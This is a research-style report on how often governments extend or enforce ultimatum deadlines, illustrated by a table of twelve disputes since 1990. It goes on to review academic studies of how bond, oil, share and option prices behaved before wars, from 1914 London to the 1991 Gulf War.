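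In May 2025 Armstrong, the *Financial Times* columnist, coined "TACO", for "Trump always chickens out". As Bloomberg's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats* explains, the label described investors who sold when Trump threatened a tariff and bought back when he retreated. Trump did not always retreat, since he imposed the August tariffs and carried out one in four of his tariff threats. Whether the strategy makes money depends on how likely other investors already think a threat is to be carried out. Betting against a threat with a 25 percent chance of coming true is profitable on average only if the market puts the chance above 25 percent. It apparently did after the April crash, and buyers earned a great deal when Trump backed down.

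By January 2026, investors feared threats less, which left less to gain from betting against that fear. Bloomberg reported that they had mostly ignored four tariff threats made in under three weeks, against Iran's trading partners, Greenland's supporters, Canada and South Korea. Shares did fall over the Greenland threat before Trump dropped it, four days after making it.

### Twelve deadlines and how often they moved

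None of these researchers reports how often those who issue threats extend their deadlines. Sechser's variables include neither deadlines nor extensions. He also counts a renewed threat with a new demand as a new case, so the repeated French and British threats over German reparations after the First World War appear as several cases. Fey and Kenkel noted only whether a crisis included an ultimatum. Bloomberg's economists put withdrawn and pending threats in the same group.

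The table below, compiled for this report, covers twelve disputes since 1990 in which a government set a deadline and the later course of events is well known. An extension is any move to a later date, even by a day or two, or any decision not to enforce the deadline for a further period. The cases are famous ones picked by hand, not a random sample, and the United States set the deadline, alone or with others, in eleven of them.

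| Demand and first deadline | Issuer | Extensions | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq to leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991 | UN Security Council, with a US-led coalition | 0 | Force, two days after the date |
| Yugoslavia to accept a settlement for Kosovo by 20 February 1999 | NATO governments | 2 | Force, from 24 March |
| Saddam Hussein to leave Iraq within 48 hours, March 2003 | United States | 0 | Force, within hours of the deadline |
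| Iran to agree to limits on its nuclear programme by 20 July 2014 | United States and five other powers | 5 | Agreement on 14 July 2015 |
| Qatar to accept 13 demands within ten days, June 2017 | Saudi Arabia and three allies | 1 | Refusal; the existing blockade continued |
| TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its US business by 19 January 2025 | United States | 5 | Deal completed in January 2026 |
| Trading partners to make deals or pay higher tariffs from 9 April 2025 | United States | 3 | Tariffs at revised rates on 7 August 2025 |
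| Iran to make a nuclear deal within two months, spring 2025 | United States | 0 | Force in June, first by Israel and then by the United States |
| Russia to stop fighting in Ukraine within 50 days, July 2025 | United States | 0 | Date brought forward, then passed without new sanctions on Russia |
| European countries to give way over Greenland by 1 February 2026 | United States | 0 | Threat withdrawn |
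| Iran to make a nuclear deal within 10 to 15 days, February 2026 | United States | 0 | Force on the ninth day |
| Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, March 2026 | United States | At least 2 | Ceasefire in April |

Six of the twelve issuers extended their deadline at least once (50 percent, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 75 percent), so this sample is too small to show whether most issuers extend. Only one of the six extended deadlines, Kosovo, ended in the use of force (17 percent, with a range of 3 to 56 percent). Of the six deadlines that issuers never extended, four ended in the use of force.

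This is only weak evidence that extensions reveal bluffers. If extensions were unrelated to the use of force, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in four. The two groups also differ in what the issuer threatened. TikTok faced a ban and the trading partners faced tariffs, so neither dispute could have ended in bombing, however many times the deadline was extended.

The extension rate is higher when counted by date instead of by dispute. Each extension creates a new deadline, so the twelve disputes contain at least 30 dates, of which issuers extended 18 (60 percent). Force followed five of the 30, or 17 percent. Two long negotiations, the Iran talks of 2014 and 2015 and the TikTok sale, account for 10 of the 18 extensions. Without them, issuers extended 8 of the remaining 18 dates, or 44 percent.

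Several entries are debatable. Trump gave Iran two months in a private letter in March 2025, and GZERO Media noted at the time that it was unclear whether Iran had to reach a deal by then or only start talking. If the two months began with the letter, they ended in May while the two sides were still negotiating, which would be an unannounced extension. Trump counted from the first talks in April and called 13 June, the day Israel attacked, day 61. If the unannounced extension counts, seven of the twelve issuers extended their deadlines, and two of those seven disputes ended in the use of force.

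Shortening a deadline can suggest resolve, but Trump retreated after shortening his deadline for Russia. On 14 July 2025 he threatened Russia and the buyers of its exports with heavy tariffs unless the war stopped within 50 days. The Statesman's *‘Will blow the hell out of them if negotiations fail’* recounts that he cut the period to "10 or 12 days" two weeks later. The new date, 8 August, passed without new sanctions on Russia, although Trump had raised tariffs on India for buying Russian oil. A week later he met President Vladimir Putin in Alaska.

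Russian shares had risen almost 3 percent after the original threat, which Responsible Statecraft took as a sign that investors doubted it. Investors who had feared immediate sanctions may also have been relieved that none would come for seven weeks. The price move alone can't separate these two explanations.

In the last row, the outcome was uncertain until the final hours. GZERO Media's *Trump's new ultimatum for Iran*, written before the 8 p.m. deadline on 7 April, named another extension as an option. According to *Trump's Art of the Ultimatum* (Bay, 2026), Trump announced the ceasefire an hour and 25 minutes before the deadline. Bay credits the threats with creating maximum leverage. The timing is consistent with that account, but equally consistent with Trump wanting a way out and taking the first offer he could call a success. Sechser would have excluded this case because the two countries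 were already at war.

### Which past cases to compare with

The same twelve disputes give quite different rates when divided up. In this second count, a threat was "carried out" if the issuer imposed the punishment it had threatened, whether bombing or tariffs.

| Disputes | Number | Extended at least once | Threat carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of military force | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Other penalties | 6 | 4 | 1 |
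| Trump since January 2025 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| All other issuers | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The largest difference is between threats of bombing and threats of other penalties. Part of it is probably real, because keeping a fleet waiting is much more expensive than postponing a tariff. At the end of 2025, for example, Trump postponed planned increases in furniture tariffs by a year, to January 2027.

A follow-through rate of five in six for military threats is far too high to hold in general, even allowing for limited strikes, because Fey and Kenkel found that only 13 percent of ultimata were followed by full-scale war. The rate comes from famous cases, and ultimata that end in war are more likely to be remembered than those that don't. Judging a new deadline by the first three or four that come to mind introduces the same bias. An older academic list had a similar flaw because it treated every war as a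 failed threat, including the 1973 attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria, which no demand had preceded. Sechser excluded such cases because they exaggerate how often threats fail.

Trump's record in the table differs little from that of the other leaders. He extended three of seven deadlines, and they extended three of five. The larger counts suggest that he carries out only a quarter to a third of what he announces, but most of those announcements concerned trade and domestic policy, so they are a poor guide to what he does when bombers are already in position. Force followed both of his nuclear ultimatums to Iran. Two cases are too few to support a rate, but they show that a rate drawn from tariff threats can mislead when applied to military ones.

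Knowing whether the issuer is a democracy helps even less. In Sechser's data, targets complied with 40 percent of threats by democracies and 42 percent of threats by other issuers, although some scholars expect democratic leaders to make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who back down.

Private deadlines are the hardest to count. Sechser found a news report from the time for more than 90 percent of his cases. He includes a few threats that began in private, such as Robert Kennedy's warning to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but nobody can count a private threat that never leaked. An issuer can also move a private deadline without embarrassment and without leaving a trace, so extensions are probably more common among all deadlines than among the public ones. Traders hear about private deadlines late or not at all.

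A trader estimating the chance of an attack after Trump's February 2026 demand on Iran would have started from about 25 percent based on tariff threats, 13 percent based on full-scale wars after ultimata, up to about 50 percent based on Sweijs's cases, or 83 percent based on the six military threats in the tally. The 83 percent figure is the least reliable, for the reasons above, and the tariff figure concerns a different kind of threat. That leaves a range of roughly 13 to 50 percent for an attack at any time in the dispute. A contract on a strike by the end of the month should cost less than that, because an attack could also have come later. By this standard, the 20 cents that traders were paying a week before the bombing was reasonable, and the record of past threats did not justify a price of 80 cents.

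## Large-sample studies of prices before wars

Economists have compared prices before and after the start of dozens or hundreds of conflicts to learn whether investors usually see wars coming, which a reasonable price for one attack on Iran cannot show. Some find that war took investors by surprise, some find that oil prices had been rising for weeks beforehand, and one group finds that shares often went up once the fighting started.

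### Government bonds at the outbreak of war

A government at war spends more, collects less tax and may stop paying its lenders, so the price of its bonds should fall as war becomes more likely. Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used government bond yields, which rise when bond prices fall, to estimate how likely investors thought war was before every conflict between 1816 and 2007, including civil wars. The study found that investors tended to underestimate the risk beforehand and react with surprise once war began, and that they did not get better at anticipating wars over those 200 years.

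Bond yields can jump when war breaks out even if investors judged the risk correctly. Suppose a bond will be worth 100 if a crisis passes and 80 if it ends in war, and investors correctly put the chance of war at 0.3. They will pay 94. The bond then falls by 14 if war comes and rises by 6 if the crisis passes. If three of ten such crises end in war, the gains and losses cancel out. But someone who studies only the three wars will see a sharp fall every time and may wrongly conclude that investors were too complacent.

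If investors had wrongly put the chance of war at 0.1, they would have paid 98. They would then lose 18 in each of the three wars and gain 2 in each of the seven peaceful endings, for an average loss of 4 per crisis. That loss shows that they underestimated the risk, and calculating it requires data on the crises that ended peacefully.

Chadefaux also raises the possibility that forecasts change what governments do. If falling bond prices frighten governments into settling, the wars that investors foresaw never happen, and the list of actual wars contains mostly the ones they missed. This resembles Gartzke's argument that governments tend to avoid the wars they can foresee. Judged only by the wars that happened, investors could look like poor forecasters even if their warnings were often good.

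Wars involving democracies caused larger shocks in Chadefaux's data, either because investors found them harder to foresee or because they expected them to do more damage.

Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, studied 313 outbreaks of violence in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020. An outbreak was either the first violent incident between two opponents in a country or an unusually deadly one after an unusually long lull. From 30 days before each outbreak to 30 days after, they compared the country's foreign-currency bonds with those of countries that had no outbreak in the whole study period.

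Bonds fell only when the government itself was fighting, as it was in 91 of the outbreaks. On a scale where 100 means full repayment, prices were 0.7 points lower on average over the following month and 1.2 points lower after 15 days. The 159 clashes between armed groups and the 63 campaigns against civilians had no clear effect on prices, although attacks on civilians received the most press coverage. Investors seem to have cared about whether the government could still repay its debt.

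Before the wars broke out, the affected countries' bonds moved in step with other countries' bonds, and newspaper coverage was flat. Coverage then rose by 175 percent within two days.

This is good evidence that investors didn't foresee these particular outbreaks, but the definition of an outbreak makes that likely. It covers only violence that began without precedent or after a long quiet, and many of the attackers were insurgents, such as the Nigerian branch of Islamic State, who do not announce deadlines. Bonds fell less when a conflict broke out if newspapers had written more about it in the preceding weeks, apparently because investors had already priced in part of the danger.

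Rexer and colleagues then asked how far the bonds should have fallen. In their model, each year of fighting reduces what bondholders receive by the same proportion as an average conflict reduces national income. They also assume that fighting in one year makes fighting in the next more likely, and that investors are at first unsure whether a real conflict has begun. The bonds' initial fall was 14 percent of what the model implies for fully informed investors, and it had reached about 75 percent after 15 days. If 1.2 points is three quarters of the correct fall, the correct fall was about 1.6 points.

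In slides for a talk on the same work, Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) rejected Chadefaux's argument that price swings after violence imply that markets misprice the risk of conflict. They are right that a fall in price is not enough to show a mistake, but according to their own model, investors made a different mistake by reacting too little in the first days. Neither their study nor Chadefaux's found that bond prices gave adequate warning, which is the result that matters most for forecasting.

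The figure of 14 percent depends heavily on the assumed cost of conflict. If lenders lose proportionally less than the country does, the correct fall is smaller and investors reacted faster than the model implies. The actual falls in bond prices also varied as one would expect if investors knew which conflicts were surprising and which were dangerous. Bonds fell by about 1.5 points in countries with no conflict in the previous ten years and hardly at all in countries with conflict in all ten. They fell by 2.4 points after the deadliest fifth of outbreaks, and by almost 2 points when the violence began in the capital.

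### Bonds after a threat

*Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) examines military threats as well as wars, which makes it more relevant to ultimatums than studies of war outbreaks alone. It uses an index of foreign-currency bonds for more than 90 countries, built from over 300,000 monthly prices going back to 1822. Military threats lowered the bond prices of the threatened states but not those of the states making the threats. Wars on a country's own territory caused sharp losses on its bonds and raised the risk of default. A one-standard-deviation war shock lowered returns on a global portfolio of these bonds by five percentage points.

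The difference between the two sides suggests that a trader can learn about an ultimatum from the target's bonds but will learn little from the issuer's. But the target's bonds can fall because investors expect an attack, sanctions, or a concession that costs the country money, so a trader can't tell from a fall whether they expect force or compliance. Monthly prices are also too coarse for most deadlines. For example, Trump's demand on Iran in February 2026 and the bombing that followed came in the same month. The method also suits Iran poorly because sanctions have long kept it from borrowing on international bond markets.

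*Geopolitical risk and emerging market sovereign risk premia*, a 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers 13 emerging economies from January 2005 to October 2025. It measures how risky lenders considered each government by the cost of insuring its debt against default for five years and by the extra yield on its bonds. Both rose with an index of geopolitical risk, and they rose more in response to threats than to violent acts. The researchers consider this consistent with lenders having already charged for much of the danger by the time violence came.

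The same pattern would appear if lenders overreacted to threats that came to nothing. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many threats were carried out and how far prices recovered after the others. Still, neither study begins with a list of wars, so their evidence on threats is more useful than most.

### Oil before the outbreak, shares after it

Omar, Wisniewski and Nolte, in *Diversifying away the Risk of War and Cross-Border Political Crisis*, used an event study to measure oil and share returns around 64 severe international crises between 1987 and 2007. They call 43 of these crises wars because direct violence, such as a border clash or a bombing, set them off. They took the average daily return over 150 trading days as normal, then added up the excess from 50 trading days before each triggering event to 50 days after it.

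Around the 43 wars, US crude oil rose on average 12.1 percent more than normal, and 7.4 points of that (61 percent) came before the first day. The S&P 500 fell 4.7 percent relative to normal, but only 1.6 points of that (about a third) came before the first day, so oil prices were a much stronger early signal than share prices.

The 43 wars are among the 64 crises, so the averages for the other 21 can be calculated from the published ones. Those 21 began with something short of direct violence, such as a mobilisation or a show of force.

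| Excess return, percent | Oil, 50 days before | Oil, from the first day | S&P 500, 50 days before | S&P 500, from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 crises set off by direct violence | +7.4 | +4.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| 21 other severe crises | +2.3 | −1.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

Oil rose about three times as much before the violent crises as before the less violent ones. Shares fell slightly more before the less violent crises, so they did not help distinguish the two groups. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether prices could be used to distinguish the groups in advance, and it favours oil. But with so few cases and such a volatile price, oil's five-point gap could easily be chance. The 21 less violent crises are also a poor substitute for crises that passed without escalating, since some may have turned violent later.

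The early rise in oil is significant by the usual statistical test, but the evidence may be weaker than the test suggests because some of the windows overlap. The 64 windows of 101 trading days add up to 6,464 days, while the whole period contains only 5,478. One climb in the oil price can therefore count as the run-up to several crises.

Omar and colleagues suggest that governments and armed forces secretly buy oil before they fight, so the oil price reflects plans unknown to share investors. This would explain the timing. Yet they also found that oil reacted no more strongly to crises involving members of OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, than to other crises. They take this to mean that demand matters as well as supply, but the result would also make sense if part of the rise in oil prices had little to do with the particular war that followed. Causation may also run the other way, since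 high oil prices can fund an aggressive government's army.

The estimated change in the S&P 500 before the wars is too imprecise to show whether shares fell or rose. Its margin of error runs from a fall of almost 5 percent to a rise of more than 1 percent.

Omar and colleagues left out the 2003 Iraq war, which began with a 48-hour ultimatum, because their database rates the severity of each crisis's opening event, and that crisis opened with declarations and weapons inspections. Their sample probably also leaves out other wars that built up slowly through diplomacy. Prices might give more warning before such wars than before a sudden border clash.

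The researchers advise investors to hold some oil permanently rather than buy it whenever war seems likely, because an outsider may understand the early price rise only in hindsight. This advice is sensible, and it is hard to reconcile with using the oil price as a warning of war.

They also found that an index of world government bonds gained 1.9 percent around 21 wars since 1995, nearly all of it from the first day onwards. This is consistent with the losses that Rexer and colleagues found in the debt of the countries where the fighting was, because the index consists mainly of the debt of rich countries, which investors buy for safety.

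### The war puzzle in share prices

Share prices can fall as a war becomes more likely and then rise when it starts. In *The war puzzle* (2014), Brune, Hens and colleagues found this pattern in several of the most expensive wars in US history. Amihud and Wohl had already found it in the 2003 Iraq war.

Brune and colleagues estimated the chance of war when no betting market existed by counting the *New York Times* articles each day that contained the word "war" and the name of the country concerned. Before the Iraq war, this count had a correlation of 0.66 with a journalist's daily estimate of the odds of invasion, so it is a usable but rough measure. They then compared changes in the count with changes in US share prices.

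Shares fell as war news increased before the Second World War, the Vietnam War, the 1991 Gulf War and the Iraq war, then rose around the start of all four. They also rose around the start of the 2001 war in Afghanistan, but its build-up was too short to test whether shares fell as war news increased. When war came as a surprise, shares fell. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 3 percent in a day after Pearl Harbor and nearly 5 percent when North Korea invaded the South in 1950. Shares lost about 5.7 percent within a week of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

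Surprise explains part of this, since shares should fall less when investors already expected the war. But the outbreak of a harmful war should never raise share prices, even if investors fully expected it.

Brune and colleagues rejected several explanations. If war stimulates the American economy, shares should also rise when war becomes more likely, but they fell. If investors move from companies that profit in peace to companies that profit in war, arms makers should gain most at the outbreak, but airlines and other travel companies did. Investors might also have expected the war to end quickly, but few people did in September 1939.

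The only explanation that passed their tests is that investors dislike uncertainty so much that they would rather have a certain war than a probable one. Suppose shares will be worth 100 in peace and 80 in war, and investors value them at their probability-weighted average minus one tenth of the variance. If the chance of war is 75%, the average is 85 and the variance is 75, so investors pay 77.5. When war breaks out, the uncertainty ends and shares rise to 80.

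This explanation reproduces the puzzle, but it implies that anyone who buys at 77.5 is certain to make money, since the worst outcome is 80. Other investors should notice this and push the price up. Brune and colleagues reject a different theory, aversion to unknown odds, because it cannot value an uncertain situation below its worst outcome, but an explanation that can is not obviously better.

It may be more realistic to treat war as a range of possible outcomes. Before the fighting, investors fear anything from a short campaign to a catastrophe, and the first days rule some of these out. Brune and colleagues object that shares rose at the very start, before anyone could have learned much, but their own dates don't fully support this. They tested each day as the possible date of the jump in share prices and kept the one that best fitted the data. That day came 4 days after the invasion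 of Poland, 5 days after the first strikes on Afghanistan and 18 days after the bombing of Iraq began in 1991. Investors therefore had time to learn something in each case, particularly in 1991.

The best-fitting date for the 2003 war was two days before the invasion, just after the ultimatum to Saddam Hussein began. Brune and colleagues suggest that investors already expected him to refuse it.

If rises and falls were equally likely, five rises after expected wars would happen by luck about one time in 32. That is suggestive, but the researchers chose the dates after looking at the prices, and Vietnam had no clear outbreak. Sorting wars into expected and surprising ones also takes judgement. The date and place of the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised many Americans, but a few days earlier 52 percent had told Gallup that they expected war with Japan in the near future.

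The puzzle makes it hard to estimate the odds of war from a share index during an ultimatum. Such an estimate assumes that each price matches one probability, but in the example shares stand at 80 both when the chance of war is 0.5 and when war is certain. A rise in shares on the day of a deadline could mean that investors expect an extension, or that the attack has begun and looks limited.

*War and the World Economy* (2006), by Gerald Schneider and Vera Troeger, compares the main American, British and French share indices with the changing intensity of three conflicts, in Iraq, Israel and the former Yugoslavia, between 1990 and 2000. Tracking intensity avoids treating war as either on or off, and allows for the possibility that investors expected an escalation before it came. Brune and colleagues credit Schneider and Troeger with the idea that an outbreak of war can raise share prices by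 reducing uncertainty. But three conflicts in one decade are too few to show how investors usually respond.

### Why the results differ

Guidolin and La Ferrara (2010), in *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict*, used a larger sample of 101 conflicts from 1974 to 2004, 72 of them internal. They compared returns in the week each conflict officially began with those predicted from the previous 100 weeks, then counted how many of the reactions were statistically significant.

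US shares rose significantly in 11.8 percent of cases and fell significantly in 7.8 percent. Chance alone should produce significant moves in about 5 percent of cases, so some of these reactions were real. In the other 80 percent, US shares did not move significantly, perhaps because investors had anticipated the conflict or didn't care about it, or because ordinary weekly movements hid the effect. On average, US shares gained 1.4 percentage points more than expected from the world market's movement, and 2.3 points in the conflicts with the most deaths.

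Guidolin and La Ferrara present the gains as exploitable, but someone who bought or sold US shares at each outbreak, according to the average reaction, would have ended 2004, after 34 years, with only about 4 percent more than someone who did the same with a world index. Nobody could have followed this rule at the time, because the average reactions could be calculated only after the period ended.

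These gains seem to contradict the 3.1 percent fall that Omar and colleagues found from the first day of a war, but the two groups studied different periods and conflicts. One week can include a brief relief rally that reverses over the following ten weeks. Most of Guidolin and La Ferrara's conflicts were civil wars, while Omar and colleagues used international crises. The benchmark probably doesn't explain the difference. Guidolin and La Ferrara measured US shares against the world market, so US shares could gain on that measure by falling less than foreign ones, but in Omar and colleagues' data they fell more.

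Guidolin and La Ferrara found that oil futures fell significantly in over 45 percent of conflicts that began in the Middle East and rose significantly in 27 percent. They think prices fall because buyers hoard oil when war seems likely and stop once it starts. The percentages match five and three cases out of eleven, so the sample was probably very small.

Averages and counts can also suggest opposite conclusions. Suppose that oil falls by 4 percent after five outbreaks of war, rises by 15 percent after three and does not move after another three. Falls outnumber rises, but the average is a rise of 2.3 percent. The average matters more to a trader who sells oil options, because the rare large rises cost the most, while the count is more useful for judging what will probably happen after the next outbreak.

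Most of these studies estimate how war affects prices, not how well prices forecast war. As Guidolin and La Ferrara acknowledge, a weak reaction to a conflict's official start may mean only that investors had anticipated it. To tell whether investors forecast a war well or the war had no economic importance, researchers need to check whether prices moved earlier and how much they move before crises that end without war.

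### The false alarms missing from the samples

The studies by Chadefaux, by Rexer and colleagues, by Guidolin and La Ferrara, and by Brune and colleagues all started from conflicts that happened. Brune and colleagues used a list of the wars that cost the United States the most, which excludes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because it did not become a war. Studies built this way can measure recall (the share of wars that prices anticipated) but not precision (the share of price warnings that were followed by war), because they leave out every false alarm.

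A study that looks only at crises that ended in war cannot measure how often prices give false alarms. Fey and Kenkel's data cover 406 crises, 57 of which ended in war. Suppose that oil rose sharply before 40 of the 57 wars, a recall of 70 percent. Recall would be the same whether oil also rose sharply in 10 of the 349 crises without war or in 200 of them. In the first case, 40 of the 50 alarms would be correct, and the oil price would be an excellent warning. In the second, only 40 of 240 alarms would be correct, or 17 percent, which is barely better than the 14 percent of all crises that ended in war.

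Omar and colleagues' average allows a rough estimate of how much a rise in oil should change a trader's view of whether war is coming. Oil's daily changes in their period had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percent, which amounts to about 17.5 percent over 50 trading days. If returns follow a bell curve, an average early rise of 7.4 percent implies that oil rose more than normal before about two thirds of the wars. In a crisis that doesn't lead to war, oil would still beat its normal return half the time if it had no tendency to rise.

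A trader who starts with a 14 percent chance of war and sees oil rise over those 50 days would therefore raise the estimate to about 18 percent, or to about 23 percent if oil rises more than 20 percent above normal. Both estimates would be lower if oil also tends to rise in crises that pass, as it did by 2.3 percent before Omar and colleagues' 21 less violent ones. They would be higher if oil prices predict war better when a government has named a date, but these samples cannot be used to test that because none of them separates wars that followed an ultimatum from the rest.

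## Prices in crises with a known date, 1914 to 2022

Single crises show more clearly than large samples how investors used a known date. Researchers have studied prices around five crises between 1914 and 2022, and in four of them the public knew of a date before the fighting began. Investors can expect a war but be wrong about the week it will start, or get both right and misjudge the economic damage. How well prices anticipated the war, its timing and its economic effect are therefore separate questions.

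### London in July 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands, and on 28 July it declared war. By 4 August Russia, Germany, France and Britain were also at war. London was then the world's biggest capital market. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) tabulates the government bond yields that *The Economist* printed each week.

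| Yield, percent | Britain | France | Germany | Russia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| 10 July | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.13 | 4.65 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 4.13 | 4.94 |
| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.69 | 3.95 | 4.13 | 5.00 |
| 31 July | 3.55 | 3.64 | 4.11 | 4.24 | 5.13 |

On 24 July, the day after the ultimatum, the British government bonds known as consols yielded 3.33 percent, the same as two days before the assassination. Consols paid £2.50 a year and had no fixed repayment date, so this yield meant a price of about £75. The price fell by 1.2 percent in the week of the ultimatum and by 6.2 percent the following week. In that second week, the interest rate on the safest commercial bills, a measure of how badly firms wanted cash, rose from about 2.6 to 5 percent.

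Newspapers were also slow to report the danger. The earliest English-language report Ferguson could find that the Balkan crisis might cause financial trouble appeared on page 19 of *The Times* on 22 July. Until then, brokers had worried more about Ireland. According to Law & Liberty's *The Financial Panic of 1914*, the ultimatum transformed London's view of the risks and set off a scramble for cash. *The Economist* wrote that on Sunday 26 July, the day after the deadline, Europe had suddenly faced the fear of a great war.

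Investors in London therefore had almost no inkling of a general war until the ultimatum. The one possible exception is in Austrian bonds, whose yield rose by 0.29 percentage points in the week to 17 July, more than in the next two weeks together. Some holders may have sensed that Vienna meant to punish Serbia, but the same yield had jumped by 0.11 points in a week in early June, before there was any crisis. Russia's yield had not moved by 24 July, so few investors can have thought that Russia would fight.

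The deadline in Austria's 48-hour ultimatum to Serbia was also of limited use to investors. It indicated when Austria might attack, but nobody had set a date for the wider war, which Britain entered ten days after the deadline passed.

No one can know how much damage investors expected, because the exchanges shut. Vienna closed on 27 July 1914, the other continental exchanges had followed by 30 July, and London and New York closed on 31 July. London did not reopen until January 1915. Ferguson thinks prices might otherwise have collapsed as badly as in 1929. Brokers traded bonds in the street during the closure, and the fragments of data they left show consols down 9.3 percent by the end of 1914.

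Ferguson's explanation is that plentiful money had lulled investors into a false sense of security. *Political risk and the international bond market*, an earlier study of the same market, starts from the fact that political events had moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. A low estimate of the danger in mid-July 1914 was not obviously foolish, because crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous decade had passed without a war between the great powers, and investors who ignored them had been right every time. Yields can't show whether investors had weighed the danger and found it small or had never thought about it, though the silence of the financial press suggests that many had not thought about it.

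### Nordic bonds, 1938 to 1940

By the late 1930s investors remembered losing savings to inflation and default because of the previous war, and Ferguson finds that they moved money defensively as soon as they saw a renewed risk. The most detailed figures come from the Nordic countries. Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, used them to check many Nordic historians' claim that few people there had felt threatened.

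The researchers first used a statistical procedure to look for dates on which a bond's average yield shifted, based on the yields alone. They then looked up what had happened around those dates. This order prevents researchers from starting with famous events and finding a price movement to match each one.

Yields on Danish government bonds traded in Stockholm rose by 0.40 percentage points in late March 1939, after Germany took over Czechoslovakia, by 1.36 points around the German-Soviet pact in August, and by 2.15 points after the Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. The increases are clear evidence that bondholders, at least, did not feel as safe as historians say the public did.

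Waldenström and Frey also estimated the probability that investors gave to each attack by dividing the yield just before it by the highest yield just after it. This treats the peacetime yield as zero, although a government at peace still pays interest. The correct formula subtracts the peacetime yield from both numbers before dividing. A rough estimate of the peacetime yield is the yield just before the attack minus all the upward shifts they found since early 1938.

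| Bond traded in Stockholm | Yield before the attack | Peak after it | Ratio of the two | Probability with the peacetime yield subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7.5% | 19% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Finland | 11% | 32% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Norway | 7% | 13% | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The corrected figures are still crude. Attributing the whole rise in yields to fear of an attack biases them upward, and using prices from the panic of the first days as the proper value of a bond in wartime biases them downward. But both methods imply that investors thought an attack was a serious possibility and, in most cases, less likely than not.

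The bonds were poor predictors of when the attacks would come. No government had named a date. The yield on Norwegian bonds in Oslo fell by 0.55 points in mid-March 1940, when Finland and the Soviet Union made peace, less than four weeks before the German invasion. Bond trading in Helsinki stopped on 11 October 1939, so there are no domestic prices for Finland in the seven weeks before the Soviet attack, the period that matters most.

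Germany never attacked Sweden, but Swedish yields in Stockholm rose by about 1.0 point between the outbreak of the Second World War and the eve of the April invasion. Norwegian yields in Oslo rose by about 0.8 points over the same months, after allowing for the fall in March. Judging by the prices each country's own investors would pay, Sweden looked at least as endangered as Norway.

Traders in Stockholm ranked the countries correctly, since Norwegian yields there rose by 3.8 points. But foreign traders reacted more strongly than domestic ones to nearly every event. The German-Soviet pact added 0.51 points to Danish yields in Copenhagen and 1.36 in Stockholm. Waldenström attributes this mainly to governments' habit of treating foreign lenders worse than domestic ones. Part of the gap in Stockholm prices between Sweden and its neighbours therefore does not reflect the risk of invasion.

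Investors also overestimated the damage at first. Danish yields jumped more than 11 points in the days after the invasion, but the lasting shift was 3.6 points.

### The UN deadline of 15 January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and in November the UN Security Council gave it until 15 January 1991 to withdraw. Oil cost about $20 a barrel before the invasion, about $40 in October and about $32 on 16 January. The bombing of Iraq began that night, and by the next day's close oil had fallen by a third, to just over $21.

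The oil price was a poor measure of the probability of war in January 1991. Oil traded at $32 a few hours before an attack that much of the world expected. Assuming a price of $20 in peace and a hypothetical $60 in war, that implies a probability of war of only 0.30. The estimate is misleading because oil traders cared less about whether there would be a war than about whether it would wreck the Gulf's oil fields.

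The oil price alone could not distinguish between those outcomes, so Melick and Thomas, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, used option prices to calculate a probability distribution for future oil prices in their paper *War and Peace* (1992). They published the finished method in *Recovering an Asset's Implied PDF from Option Prices* (1997). A PDF, or probability density function, is a curve that is highest over the most likely prices.

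Suppose that oil futures for delivery in a few weeks cost $30 and that traders see three possible outcomes. Oil returns to $20 if the crisis ends without damage, stays at $30 if it drags on, and jumps to $60 if war destroys Gulf supplies. An option to buy at $40 pays $20 in the last case and nothing in the others, so if it costs $3, the chance of destruction is 3/20, or 0.15. The other two outcomes share the remaining 0.85. The average of the three prices, weighted by their chances, must be $30, so the chance of $20 is 0.45 and the chance of $30 is 0.40. Traders who were certain of $30 would also have paid $30 for the future, but nothing for the option.

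Each of the three outcomes could lead to a range of prices, so Melick and Thomas gave each one its own probability curve, with a centre and a width, and added the curves together in proportion to their weights. This leaves eight unknown numbers: three centres, three widths and two weights, since the three weights must sum to one. Any set of values for these numbers implies a price for every option on the market, and they chose the set whose prices came closest to those traders paid.

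Because holders could exercise these options on any day before expiry, no simple formula connects an option's price to the curve. Melick and Thomas instead used a lower and an upper limit on the price. The lower limit is the option's average payoff at expiry, discounted for interest, and the upper limit is the same payoff without the discount. With interest at 7 percent and two months to run, the limits are only about 1 percent apart, so it hardly matters when holders exercise.

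The usual method at the time assumed a distribution with a single peak, which makes prices near the futures price the most likely. *Using Options Prices to Infer PDF's for Asset Prices* (1996), a revised version of the work, reports a distribution for the Gulf crisis that differs significantly from the one that standard techniques produce. The paper's distribution gave substantial weight to a major disruption of supplies, as traders and the press were doing, and also allowed for a return to normal. A single peak around $32 would have put most of the weight on prices near that level, although the price would soon have moved away from it whether war spared oil supplies or severely disrupted them.

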